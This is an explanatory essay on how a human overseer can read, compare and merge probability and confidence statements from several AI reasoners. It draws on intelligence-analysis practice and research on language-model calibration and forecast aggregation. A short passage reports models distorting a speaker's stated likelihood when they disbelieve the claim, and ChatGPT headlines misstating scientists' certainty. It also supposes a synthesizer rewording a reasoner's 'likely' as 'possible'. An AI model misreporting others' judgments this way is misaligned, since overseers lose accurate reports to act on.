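Models assigned somewhat higher probabilities than people did to most of the other words. People read "likely" as 69 percent and "unlikely" as 16 percent on average, and the models' readings averaged about 5 points higher across the two words. The difference was about 4 points for "probable" and "improbable", and only about 1 point for "very likely" and "very unlikely". The paper's abstract emphasizes an upward bias for negative words, but positive words shifted upward too. The evidence that negative words shifted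 further is weak, since they shifted only about 2 points more on average, and less than that for the typical model.

Asking a model to explain its answer usually made its own answers more consistent, but increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd mistakes. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a 50 percent chance, and one small open model assessed how likely the prompt's wording was to occur in ordinary text. So four reasoners may mean different things by "likely" even if they all think carefully before writing it.

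Older models' readings were further from people's. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a survey of 123 people and found significant differences on 12 of 17 expressions. The median readings of "likely" were 15 points apart, although those of "almost certain" and "highly likely" matched. GPT-4's median reading of "we doubt", which Kent had listed as a synonym for "probably not", differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, so a panel working in several languages may not share one scale. The two studies used different prompts and human surveys, so comparing them can't show exactly how much models have improved.

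### When a synthesizer turns numbers into words

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a probability, asked for a word or phrase to describe it, and later asked the same model what probability that word or phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four smaller models were off by more than 25 points on average, which is the error they would have had by always answering 50.

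An error of 7 points could move C's 18 percent up to the overseer's threshold. This is a favourable test, because the same model chose the word and read it, whereas in a real report a model picks the word and a person interprets it. If a synthesizer described the mean of 28 percent as "unlikely", a typical person would take that to mean about 16 percent and release. Kent noted in a 1964 footnote that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would probably sound much more dismissive than the writer intended.

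A synthesizer that receives words has a further difficulty, because it must report what another reasoner meant even though it may have its own view on the question. Belem and colleagues gave ten models statements in which a named person called some claim "likely", "possible" and so on, and asked how probable that person thought it was. The answers should not have depended on whether the claim was true, but six of the best models gave answers that were on average 7 points lower when it was false, and about 50 points lower for the word "possible". People showed a much smaller bias.

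The same tendency appeared in summaries. ChatGPT wrote headlines for two similarly structured passages in which scientists considered something "probable". In the headlines, the scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, while a study suggests a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. The vaccine headline misreports how sure the scientists in the passage were, even though scepticism about the claim is justified. In the running case, a synthesizer that found the test results convincing might similarly change D's "likely" to "possible". The models tested were from 2024. Petridis and colleagues did not test whether newer models still do this, because they presented the words without any speaker or claim.

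The simplest precaution is to have the reasoners give percentages and the synthesizer copy them. This also helps when somebody later shortens the report. Using messages from official documents, Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found that people pass on numbers more accurately than words. A program can also compare the percentages directly, which avoids mistaking 55 and 80 for agreement or treating "probable" and "likely" as a dispute.

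If D had written only that a serious defect was "possible", the synthesizer should ask D for a percentage rather than choose one itself. D might reply that it can't estimate the chance until somebody tests the recovery code. Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for this situation, but a reader could take the word to mean almost anything from zero to 50 percent. The report should say that D could not estimate the risk and name the test that would let it do so.

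## What should a confidence statement add to a probability?

The overseer can learn from D's 70 percent how likely D thinks a defect is, but not how much D knows about the release. The same gap exists between two coins, one that has come up heads in 500 of a thousand tosses and one that has never been tossed and may be bent towards either side. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 percent for both, but the estimate for the first coin deserves much more confidence. If each coin then comes up heads in nine of its next ten tosses, the estimate for the first hardly changes (to 50.4 percent), while the estimate for the second rises to 83 percent, assuming that every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start.

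### A rule made for confused readers

ODNI forbids putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, and the only reason it gives is "to avoid confusion". For example, a reader may well take "We have low confidence that a serious defect is unlikely" as a warning that a defect is likely. Two sentences are safer: "A serious defect is unlikely. Our confidence is low because nobody has tested the recovery code."

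A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, traces the rule to complaints from senior officials. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and the writers of the President's Daily Brief to separate the two statements. The 2015 directive extended the rule to every agency.

By then analysts had used the word "confidence" for sixty years without agreeing on its meaning. In the 1950s it meant the margin of error around a number, such as Soviet industrial output. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for each judgment and a letter for its sources, but soon gave up. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts that a director of the agency wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. A 1984 "Confidence Level Table" matched probability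 words with numbers, so it described likelihood. The 2002 Iraq estimate assigned confidence levels without explaining them. After Congress demanded clearer statements of uncertainty, the 2007 directive required analysts to give a confidence level, but it didn't define the term either.

Most agencies settled on three levels, "high", "moderate" and "low", but used different criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions a judgment needed, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. The same judgment could therefore get "high" from one agency and "moderate" from another. Most reports seem to have used "moderate" by default, so readers could learn very little from the label.

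The university's authors also doubted that likelihood and confidence can vary freely. Their example of nonsense was a low-confidence forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. But *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, describes a similar judgment that CIA director Michael Hayden gave George W. Bush in 2007. It concerned al-Kibar, a site where Syria was building a nuclear reactor. Hayden had no real doubt that the site belonged to a weapons programme, but he gave the judgment with low confidence because nobody had found the programme's other parts. Bush's policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, and he decided not to attack. The combination of near-certainty and low confidence made sense because Hayden's judgment rested on general reasoning about Syria, with little direct evidence.

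The university's paper set out four options for reform. The agencies could keep the confidence levels and write better guidance, rebuild the concept of confidence (which came from statistics and may not suit judgments made without numbers), replace it with something else, or do nothing. The paper recommended none of these and invited comments from readers. The current directive still doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

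### How far could the estimate move?

A bet on the next toss has the same chance of winning with the tested coin as with the untested one, so Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that many people's preference for the tested coin is a mistake. The difference between the coins does matter to someone who can toss the coin a few times before betting. They therefore propose that analysts state an estimate's responsiveness, which is how far it might move if new information arrived within a given period.

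Suppose the overseer must decide whether to hold two other releases, each with a 60 percent chance of a serious defect. Holding a release costs $100,000 and a defect in service costs $400,000, so she would hold both if she had to decide at once. But she can first pay an engineer $5,000 to spend an afternoon on either one.

For one release, all the doubt concerns a single piece of code, and the afternoon's test will show whether it has a defect. There is a 60 percent chance that it does and the engineer holds the release, and a 40 percent chance that she can release safely. If she waits for the result, her expected cost is $5,000 plus 60 percent of $100,000, or $65,000, so she should wait.

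For the other release, the engineers have already tried every test they can think of. Another afternoon might move the estimate to 50 or 70 percent, with equal probability. She would hold the release in both cases, so waiting would raise her cost from $100,000 to $105,000.

Waiting isn't always worthwhile either, even when the new estimate might cross her threshold. If waiting for the afternoon had a one-in-five chance of lowering the estimate to 20 percent, and would otherwise raise it to 70, she might end up releasing. But a 20 percent risk of a $400,000 defect has an expected cost of $80,000, almost as much as holding, and her expected total cost if she waited would be $101,000.

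In each of these examples, the possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to 60 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that they must, because an analyst who expects the estimate to rise should already have raised it. The overseer can use this to check a reasoner's statement. If D's estimate of 70 percent would fall to 15 when every record survives an interrupted save, and rise to 99 when one is lost, D must put the chance of losing a record at about two in three. If D also says that every record will probably survive, that contradicts its figures.

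An estimate's responsiveness to further study can differ sharply from the quality of its evidence. Any estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China by 2030 is largely speculation, but another month of study would hardly change it. Responsiveness also depends on how much time and money somebody will spend on the question. A reasoner can only list the tests it has thought of, so reasoner A might report that nothing could change its 10 percent estimate this week because it hasn't thought of interrupting a save.

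In their later paper, Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore keep two other meanings of confidence alongside responsiveness: how reliable the evidence is, and how widely reasonable analysts could differ. The reliability of the evidence can matter even when waiting for more would be pointless. For example, a jury shouldn't convict on a strong hunch, even if more evidence is unlikely to emerge.

### Do officials use this information?

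Friedman and Zeckhauser tested the three meanings on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in 2016. Each read about three invented decisions, such as whether to raid a compound where hostages might be held. In the hostage story, analysts put the chance that the hostages were there at 60 or 75 percent. They also said that they had little or plenty of reliable evidence, that they disagreed slightly or significantly, and that more investigation could or would not substantially change their estimate. The participants then rated several statements from 1 to 7, including whether decision makers should gather more information first.

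All three kinds of confidence influenced the ratings. Responsiveness affected the wish to gather more information about twice as much as it affected any other rating. The average support for waiting was:

| | Analysts disagree significantly | Analysts disagree slightly |
|---|---|---|
| More investigation could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| More investigation would not change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

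Disagreement among the analysts made the officials more inclined to wait when they had no prospect of new information, but had no detectable effect when they did. The officials may have doubted that analysts who disagreed so much had learned all they could. But an overseer could also delay a release just because its reviewers disagree, even if nothing she could learn in the meantime would settle the matter. Anyone reporting dissent should therefore say whether a delay would help.

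This experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it shows that officials use such statements, but not that they decide better with them. In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence for each one. They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time, and their ratings differed between questions in consistent ways. Untrained people can evidently tell the three apart. The experiment did not check whether the forecasts they called firm changed less.

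### Are AI models as accurate as they claim?

AI researchers usually use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. Intelligence agencies would call this a likelihood. Researchers can check it against results. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, on 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 percent.

Models still tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on easier ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within one year, they reported a 34 percent chance of being right, but the true chance was below 10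 percent. When they had to guess it to within twenty years, they reported about 80 percent, and the true chance was 92 percent. On these age questions, the stated confidence of reasoning models followed the true chances closely (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.48 for the other models).

Some newer models do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among the four options and always claimed 25 percent would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a person who had internet access and a minute per question. But five models scored worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini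 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, so the overseer can't assume that a recent model is well calibrated. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tests three models on tasks that are closer to software review than quiz questions are, such as configuring a system or repairing code. The models predicted their chance of success before they started. The strongest, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 and 15 percentage points on two sets of tasks, and a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was overconfident by 38 and 41. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models simply asked for a percentage state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right.

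Part of the problem is that models' stated confidence doesn't reflect their internal information about accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Steering the stated number to match the signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold, but this requires access to the model's internals. Training is another option, and in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent rewarded for matching its stated confidence to the eventual outcome learned to recognise early which tasks it would fail. The experiments used two simple text-based worlds, and the agent learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones more than good attempts from bad.

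### What readers infer from wording and length

Even when a model has a good internal estimate, its prose may not convey it. In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read models' answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which users normally don't see.

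One test measured how often a correct answer received a higher probability than an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78 percent, while estimates by people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 60 percent. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If A wrote three paragraphs about the tests it had read and D wrote two lines about the recovery code, the overseer might trust A more just because its explanation was longer. Wording also had a strong effect, and a more useful one. People lowered their estimates when an explanation began "I am not sure" and raised them when it began "I am sure".

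Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, probably because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The overseer is better placed because she can send an engineer. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old, so the sizes of these gaps may have changed. But the effect of length concerns how people read, so a better model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

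### Comparing one reasoner's confidence with another's

Suppose A and D both add "high confidence" to their estimates. A's statement may mean that the tests certainly passed, and D's that it has read the recovery code closely. The overseer can't compare the two statements because they describe different things. The company could fix part of this problem by giving every reasoner the same definition of "high confidence".

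A shared definition isn't enough if some reasoners judge their own chances less accurately than others. On one task that Suvarna and colleagues describe, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

A track record lets the company correct for this. If D's stated confidence has been 90 percent a hundred times and D was right 80 times, the company should treat its next 90 percent as roughly 80. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applies a smoother version of this correction to each model, using questions with known answers, before comparing or combining anything. The record has to be fairly long, because chance alone would typically move an 80 percent success rate by 4 percentage points over a hundred cases and by 13 over ten. It should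 also come from similar work, since the same model can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Even perfect calibration doesn't show that a reasoner has examined the case at hand. If one release in ten contains a serious defect, a model that always answers "10 percent" without opening a file is perfectly calibrated. A could have reached its 10 percent the same way. To find out, the overseer needs to know what A looked at and what would change its estimate.

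### Why the spread of estimates is not a confidence level

Close agreement among the reasoners is not enough for high confidence. A, B and C share the same test results, so one interrupted save could overturn all three estimates. Reasoners can also disagree when they have a great deal of evidence, as climate scientists can when they use rigorous but different models.

Answers can also differ for harmless reasons, such as a question having several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of estimating confidence in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, using 12,000 factual questions, some of which had several correct answers. As the number of correct answers rose, models were right more often, but their estimated confidence fell because the correct answers differed from one another. Similarly, four reasoners each asked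 to name one weakness in a release might name four different weaknesses, all of them real.

Elahi and colleagues show how agreement between agents can inflate their combined probability. If two agents give the same answer to a yes-or-no question and each reports an 80 percent chance of being right, the formula for independent advisers gives a combined chance of 94 percent. In their experiments, with agents that had read each other's reasoning, this formula produced overconfident estimates. They corrected these by multiplying the combined evidence (the sum of the logarithms of the two agents' odds) by a discount fitted to past results. A discount of one half would reduce the 94 percent to 80, the same as if only one agent had answered.

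## When should diverging estimates be merged into one number?

An overseer who must compare four estimates with one threshold would find a single number easier to use. President Barack Obama faced a similar problem in the spring of 2011, when his advisers disagreed about whether Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe the debate using journalists' accounts. At one meeting, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95 percent. Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, put it at 60 percent. Most people put it at about 80 percent, and some went as low as 40 or 30.

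Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". He concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty and ordered the raid, which found and killed bin Laden.

Morell said that everyone was looking at the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of past experience, so unequal access to secrets doesn't seem to explain the spread. He had taken part in the debate about Iraq's weapons, which had made him wary of drawing conclusions from partial information. The lowest estimate came from a red team, a group of analysts told to argue against the evidence.

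### Does a range always imply a single number?

Friedman and Zeckhauser think that the advisers should have given Obama one probability, with a separate statement of how far it might move. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who holds a belief can put a number on it. Suppose you can win a prize either if a certain foreign leader falls this year or if you draw a red marble from an urn in which 30 of the 100 marbles are red. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 percent. Changing the number of red marbles until you no longer care which bet you take reveals your probability.
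2. Doubt between two probabilities reduces to one probability. If one urn has 40 red marbles in a hundred, another has 80, and you can't tell them apart, your chance of drawing red is 60 percent. The same holds if you find estimates of 40 and 80 percent equally plausible.
3. More credible estimates get more weight. If 80 percent is twice as credible as 40, the answer is 67 percent.
4. Several people's estimates combine in the same way, as long as they all have the same evidence. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent.

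Obama's fifty-fifty estimate was well below that average. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he gave the low estimates too much weight, either out of caution or because people tend to fall back on "fifty-fifty" on complicated questions.

Their method can give answers other than 69 percent. That average counts each figure once, although most of the people at the meeting estimated about 80 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the red team's estimate deserves less weight because its instructions biased it downward. Leaving it out raises the average to 78 percent. They accept that any weights will be subjective, but want the analysts to choose them, since a president knows less about the evidence and may barely know the people advising him.

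The first two steps are more controversial. In an experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg, people could bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles or on one with an unknown mixture. Most prefer the known urn, whether the prize is for drawing red or black. If they had a single probability for each colour in the unknown urn, they would have to think red and black were both less than 50 percent likely, which is impossible because the two must add up to 100 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore treat this "ambiguity aversion" as a fallacy. They argue that caution belongs in the judgment of how bad each outcome would be, and that an adviser who lowers the estimated chance of a successful raid, or raises that of a terrorist attack, to be on the safe side confuses how likely an outcome is with how much it matters.

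Supporters of imprecise probabilities would reply that people may have a range of probabilities for the unknown urn, such as 30 to 70 percent, rather than a single one. Someone who judges every bet by the worst probability in that range can prefer the known urn for both colours without contradicting herself.

The overseer could use the same worst-case rule. If a defect would cost $400,000, estimates from 10 to 70 percent put the expected cost of releasing between $40,000 and $280,000. Holding costs $100,000, so under this rule she would hold. But the rule always lets the most pessimistic reasoner decide. If twenty equally good reasoners said 5 percent and one said 30, she would still have to hold. The range is more useful when all of it lies on one side of her threshold, because then she can act without merging the estimates.

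Friedman and Zeckhauser's claim also applies only to someone who has to choose now. A range and its midpoint can mean different things to someone who could gather more information first, as with the tested and untested coins.

### What did Obama mean by fifty-fifty?

Obama told the meeting, "this is a flip of the coin". The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, dispute that he was giving a probability. They think he meant that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there. Obama later said that he had been given "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", which fits their reading.

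His other remarks don't settle the matter. The Washington Times reported that he called it "a 55/45 situation" in a television interview after the raid. That sounds like an estimate, but he then explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. He also told the raiding team that he had "fifty-fifty confidence" in bin Laden's presence and complete confidence in them, according to a New Yorker article quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Getting bin Laden* (2011).

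Even if Kay and King are right, Obama still had to judge whether the raid was worth the risk of finding somebody else in the compound, which amounts to a view about his threshold. According to the news story *US Rolled Dice in bin Laden Raid*, CIA director Leon Panetta believed the public would support an operation even if the odds were only fifty-fifty. If Obama's threshold was below that, 50, 69 and 78 percent were all high enough to justify the raid, and the choice of weights didn't affect the decision.

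### Where the threshold comes from

In the running case, the choice of weights does affect the decision. The overseer's threshold follows from two costs. If p is the chance of a serious defect, releasing has an expected cost of p × $400,000, while holding costs $100,000 whatever happens. These are equal when

p = cost of delay / cost of a defect = 100,000 / 400,000 = 25 percent

This assumes that the engineers would use the delay to find and fix any serious defect. If they would find only four in five, holding would prevent only 80 percent of the expected loss, and the threshold would rise to 100,000 / (0.8 × 400,000), or about 31 percent. If a defect would cost ten times as much as a delay, the original formula would give a threshold of 10 percent. The AI reasoners can estimate p without this information, and the overseer can change the threshold without new estimates.

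A threshold also depends on the alternatives. Obama's advisers considered bombing the compound, which would have put fewer American troops at risk than a raid but might have destroyed any proof that bin Laden was there. The same probability could have justified one operation but not the other.

### Three averages, two decisions

The three most common ways of merging probabilities give different results for 10, 15, 18 and 70 percent:

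| Rule | Method | Result | At a 25% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the estimates and divide by four | 28% | Hold |
| Log-odds average | Convert each estimate to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), take the mean, and convert back | 24% | Release |
| Median | Take the midpoint of the two middle estimates | 16.5% | Release |

The mean fits the story of the urns, in which one of the four estimates is right and nobody knows which. It depends on how high D's estimate is, and would fall below the threshold if that estimate were 56 percent instead of 70. D's estimate affects the median only by being higher than the other three, so the median would be 16.5 percent whether that estimate were 19 percent or 99.

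The log-odds average is more sensitive than the mean to claims of near-certainty. If A had said 0.1 percent instead of 10, the mean would have fallen only from 28 to 26 percent, but the log-odds average would have dropped from 24 to 9. This makes sense if A has strong grounds for being almost certain, but if A is merely overconfident, one careless answer can outweigh D's objection. A single answer of exactly zero makes the log-odds average zero, unless another reasoner answers 100 percent.

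The company should fix the rule in advance, so that a manager can't pick the one that gives the answer he wants.

The overseer may not have to choose between the rules. Suppose that the only doubt concerns the recovery code and that a $5,000 test would settle it. Testing first costs $5,000 plus p × $100,000, since she will have to hold the release if the test finds a defect. That comes to about $33,000 using the mean, $29,000 using the log-odds average and $21,500 using the median. Acting at once would cost $100,000, $96,000 and $66,000 respectively. Testing first is much cheaper under all three rules, even though they would lead her to different decisions without the test.

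### When an average is worse than either estimate

Friedman and Zeckhauser assume that everyone has seen the same evidence, and they give an example of what goes wrong when people haven't. Two analysts start out believing there is a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour this year. One learns that the country has secretly imported large quantities of arms, and raises the estimate to 30 percent. The other learns that its air force has held large, unannounced exercises, and raises the estimate to 40 percent. The average is 35 percent. But if each analyst had known what the other knew, both estimates would presumably have been higher.

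Bayes's theorem shows how much higher. The starting odds are 1 to 19. An estimate of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7, so the arms imports multiplied the odds by about 8.1. An estimate of 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, so the exercises multiplied them by about 12.7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the combined odds are

(1/19) × 8.1 × 12.7 ≈ 5.4 to 1

This is a probability of 84 percent, far above either estimate. "Independent given the truth" means that countries that import arms are no more likely than others to hold exercises, both among countries about to attack and among those that are not. If a general rearmament programme would produce both the imports and the exercises, the second clue adds less and the right figure is lower.

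Multiplying can go wrong in the other direction when reasoners share evidence. Suppose 20 percent of comparable releases have a serious defect, and passing the tests lowers the chance to 15 percent. Three reasoners who each report 15 percent after reading those results are all relying on the same piece of evidence. Counting it three times would push the estimate down to 8 percent.

D knows that the tests passed and has also read the recovery code, so D may have all of A's evidence and more. Averaging their two estimates would then mix one that accounts for the code with one that doesn't. The company should show the code to A, B and C and ask for new estimates. If they read it carefully and still say 10 to 18 percent, they disagree with D about what the code does, and averaging becomes easier to defend.

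### Sorting disagreements by their source

Whether to merge estimates depends on why they differ. Friedman and Zeckhauser attribute differences between analysts to their prior assumptions, information and techniques. AI reasoners can also disagree because they understood the question differently, because their values affected their estimates, or because the same model gives different answers on different runs.

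| What differs | How it might look in the running case | Should the company merge the estimates? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading of the question | D counts records lost in a power cut as a serious defect, and A doesn't | No. It should define "serious defect" and ask again |
| Evidence | Only D has read the recovery code | Not yet. It should share the code and ask again |
| Assumptions | B expects this release to resemble past ones, and D doesn't | Yes, if nobody can check who is right |
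| Methods | A relies on tests, and D traces the code line by line | Yes, unless a method is slanted on purpose |
| Values | D raises its estimate because losing records would be terrible | No. It should ask D for the unshaded probability |
| Chance | D says 62 percent on one run and 78 on the next | Yes |

When reasoners interpret the question differently, the average of their estimates isn't an estimate for either interpretation. One warning sign is a set of estimates that can't all be true, such as a higher chance that a candidate wins by at least five points than by at least one. AI forecasters often give such sets when they answer related questions separately, according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). If A gives "a defect that loses records" a higher chance than "a serious defect", it must be using a narrower definition of "serious" than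 the overseer is.

Differences in assumptions are harder to deal with, because more evidence may not remove them. Morell's memory of Iraq may have biased him, or it may have corrected other people's overconfidence. If nobody can tell which, an average is a reasonable compromise. But the overseer may know something the reasoners don't, for example that a new team wrote this release, so past releases are a poor guide to it. She can use that knowledge only if she learns what B assumed.

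Value judgments should be reflected in the overseer's threshold, not in the probability estimates. If D has raised its estimate because lost records would be a disaster, and the overseer has already lowered her threshold for the same reason, the company will count the same concern twice. A merged number would hide this, because nobody could tell how much of it reflected probability and how much reflected caution.

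Averaging is best justified when estimates differ by chance, but the company should average each reasoner's runs before merging the reasoners' estimates. If it runs D ten times, gets about 70 percent each time, and averages those ten answers with single answers from A, B and C, the result is 57 percent. D then has ten times the weight of each other reasoner only because somebody reran it. Averaging D's runs first gives all four reasoners equal weight and brings the mean back to 28 percent.

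### What an average can and can't guarantee

Forecasting researchers can test merged estimates on thousands of questions about elections, prices and other events whose outcomes are now known. They usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, on which lower is better and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use an identity that explains why averaging tends to help. For any set of estimates and either outcome,

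squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the mean

In the running case, the members' average squared distance from their mean is 0.059. If the release is sound, their average squared error is 0.139 and the mean's is 0.080. If it is defective, the figures are 0.574 and 0.515. The mean's squared error is 0.059 lower than the members' average either way, but A is closer to the truth than the mean if the release is sound, and D is closer if it is defective.

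Adding a poor forecaster can increase disagreement, but it also raises the average error in the identity, so a panel doesn't necessarily improve as its members disagree more. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining evaluators' predictions of how well new ventures would do rarely improved on the best single evaluator, and often gave worse results when weaker evaluators were added. The main exception was a pair of strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. Their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the real results, compared with 0.74 and 0.71 separately, but the gain was not statistically significant.

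Averaging estimates helps little when the models agree closely. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models predicted the results of 104 football matches. Their probabilities had an average correlation of 0.94, and averaging them improved the predictions only slightly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between models' errors. By the formula for effective votes, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

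Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models. On 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, the best combination used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out worsened the combined forecast most because its predictions differed most from those of the other leading models. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made almost no difference, since either could replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so the benefit is likely to be smaller on new questions.

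### Mean, median or learned weights?

The choice between mean and median hardly matters when the estimates come from repeated runs of one system. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several copies of an AI agent independently search the news and estimate a probability. A single run scored 0.1182 (lower is better). Over ten runs, the mean scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the mean without the highest and lowest estimates 0.1142. In a separate test, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

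The rules differ more when the estimates come from different models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models about events that took place after their training data ended. The mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343 (lower is better), and the log-odds average did worse than both. All three scores are worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. The models could not search the internet, and their mean was no better than chance at telling events that happened from events that didn't. The mean may have scored best simply because it made their overconfident guesses less extreme.

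Learned weights did better. Douven fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to 160 older questions and scored 0.241 on the new ones, slightly better than always answering 50 percent. The regression gave nine of the fifteen models negative weights, so a high estimate from one of them lowered the combined probability. Such a rule can exploit a model's consistent mistakes, but an overseer would struggle to understand why a high estimate from D made a defect look less likely.

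In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested learned weights on a much larger scale. They sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and combined pairs of models that were each weaker than the best model in their group. With weights learned from past questions, 28 percent of the 1,121 pairs matched or beat that best model, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary mean and 5 percent for the log-odds average. Even the ordinary mean beat both of its members for 66 percent of pairs. Combining three models instead of two added one more group in which some combination of weaker models matched the best one, and combining four or five brought no further gain.

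Peng and colleagues fitted each set of weights on roughly 500 or more past questions. A company with forty past releases doesn't have enough data to fit weights reliably. It would probably do better to start with a plain mean and keep records.

### Should the average be more extreme?

Some forecasters extremize an average, which means pushing it away from 50 percent. They convert it to log-odds, multiply by a factor greater than one, and convert it back. With a factor of √3 (about 1.73), an average of 70 percent becomes 81 percent.

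As Peng and colleagues recount, Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for extremizing. People tend to avoid probabilities near 0 and 100 percent, and each forecaster may know only part of the evidence. The second reason applies to the two analysts in the war example, whose estimates of 30 and 40 percent should have combined to 84. But extremizing would *lower* their average of 35 percent, because it pushes estimates away from a starting point of 50 percent, and the analysts started at 5.

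Evidence from AI forecasters on whether to push an average away from 50 percent is mixed. Alur and colleagues found that their system hedged too much towards 50 percent, and multiplying the log-odds of its average forecast by √3 improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 (lower is better). A year later, Yuan and colleagues, including Alur, tried the same correction on newer questions with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. They report that it made the score 1.7 percent worse, whereas averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6 percent.

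In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), the opposite correction worked. The models overestimated how likely events were, and shrinking their estimates improved every method tested on both sets of questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that one model was overconfident on prediction-market questions and underconfident on questions about economic statistics, so no single factor could correct both.

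In the running case, extremizing turns the mean of 28 percent into 17, so an overseer who was going to hold the release would let it go ahead. The reasons for extremizing hardly apply here, because A, B and C rely on the same tests, and their agreement therefore doesn't indicate separate evidence that the mean has failed to combine. A company should extremize only if its own records show that its panel's averages have been too close to 50 percent on similar questions.

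### Letting a language model do the merging

A synthesizer that reads the reasons behind estimates can still merge them less accurately than a formula. Alur and colleagues gave a language model ten forecasts with their reasoning and asked it for a final probability. It scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. When they asked it to pick the best of the ten forecasts, it scored 0.1191. The model tended to give too much weight to outliers. In the running case, such a synthesizer might favor D's answer just because it stands out.

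Changing the task gave a better result. The model identified where the forecasters disagreed and searched for facts that could settle the matter, such as how often similar events had happened before. It then proposed a new probability and rated its confidence that the change was an improvement. The system used the new probability only when that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the mean. This scored 0.1125, a small gain over the mean's 0.1140.

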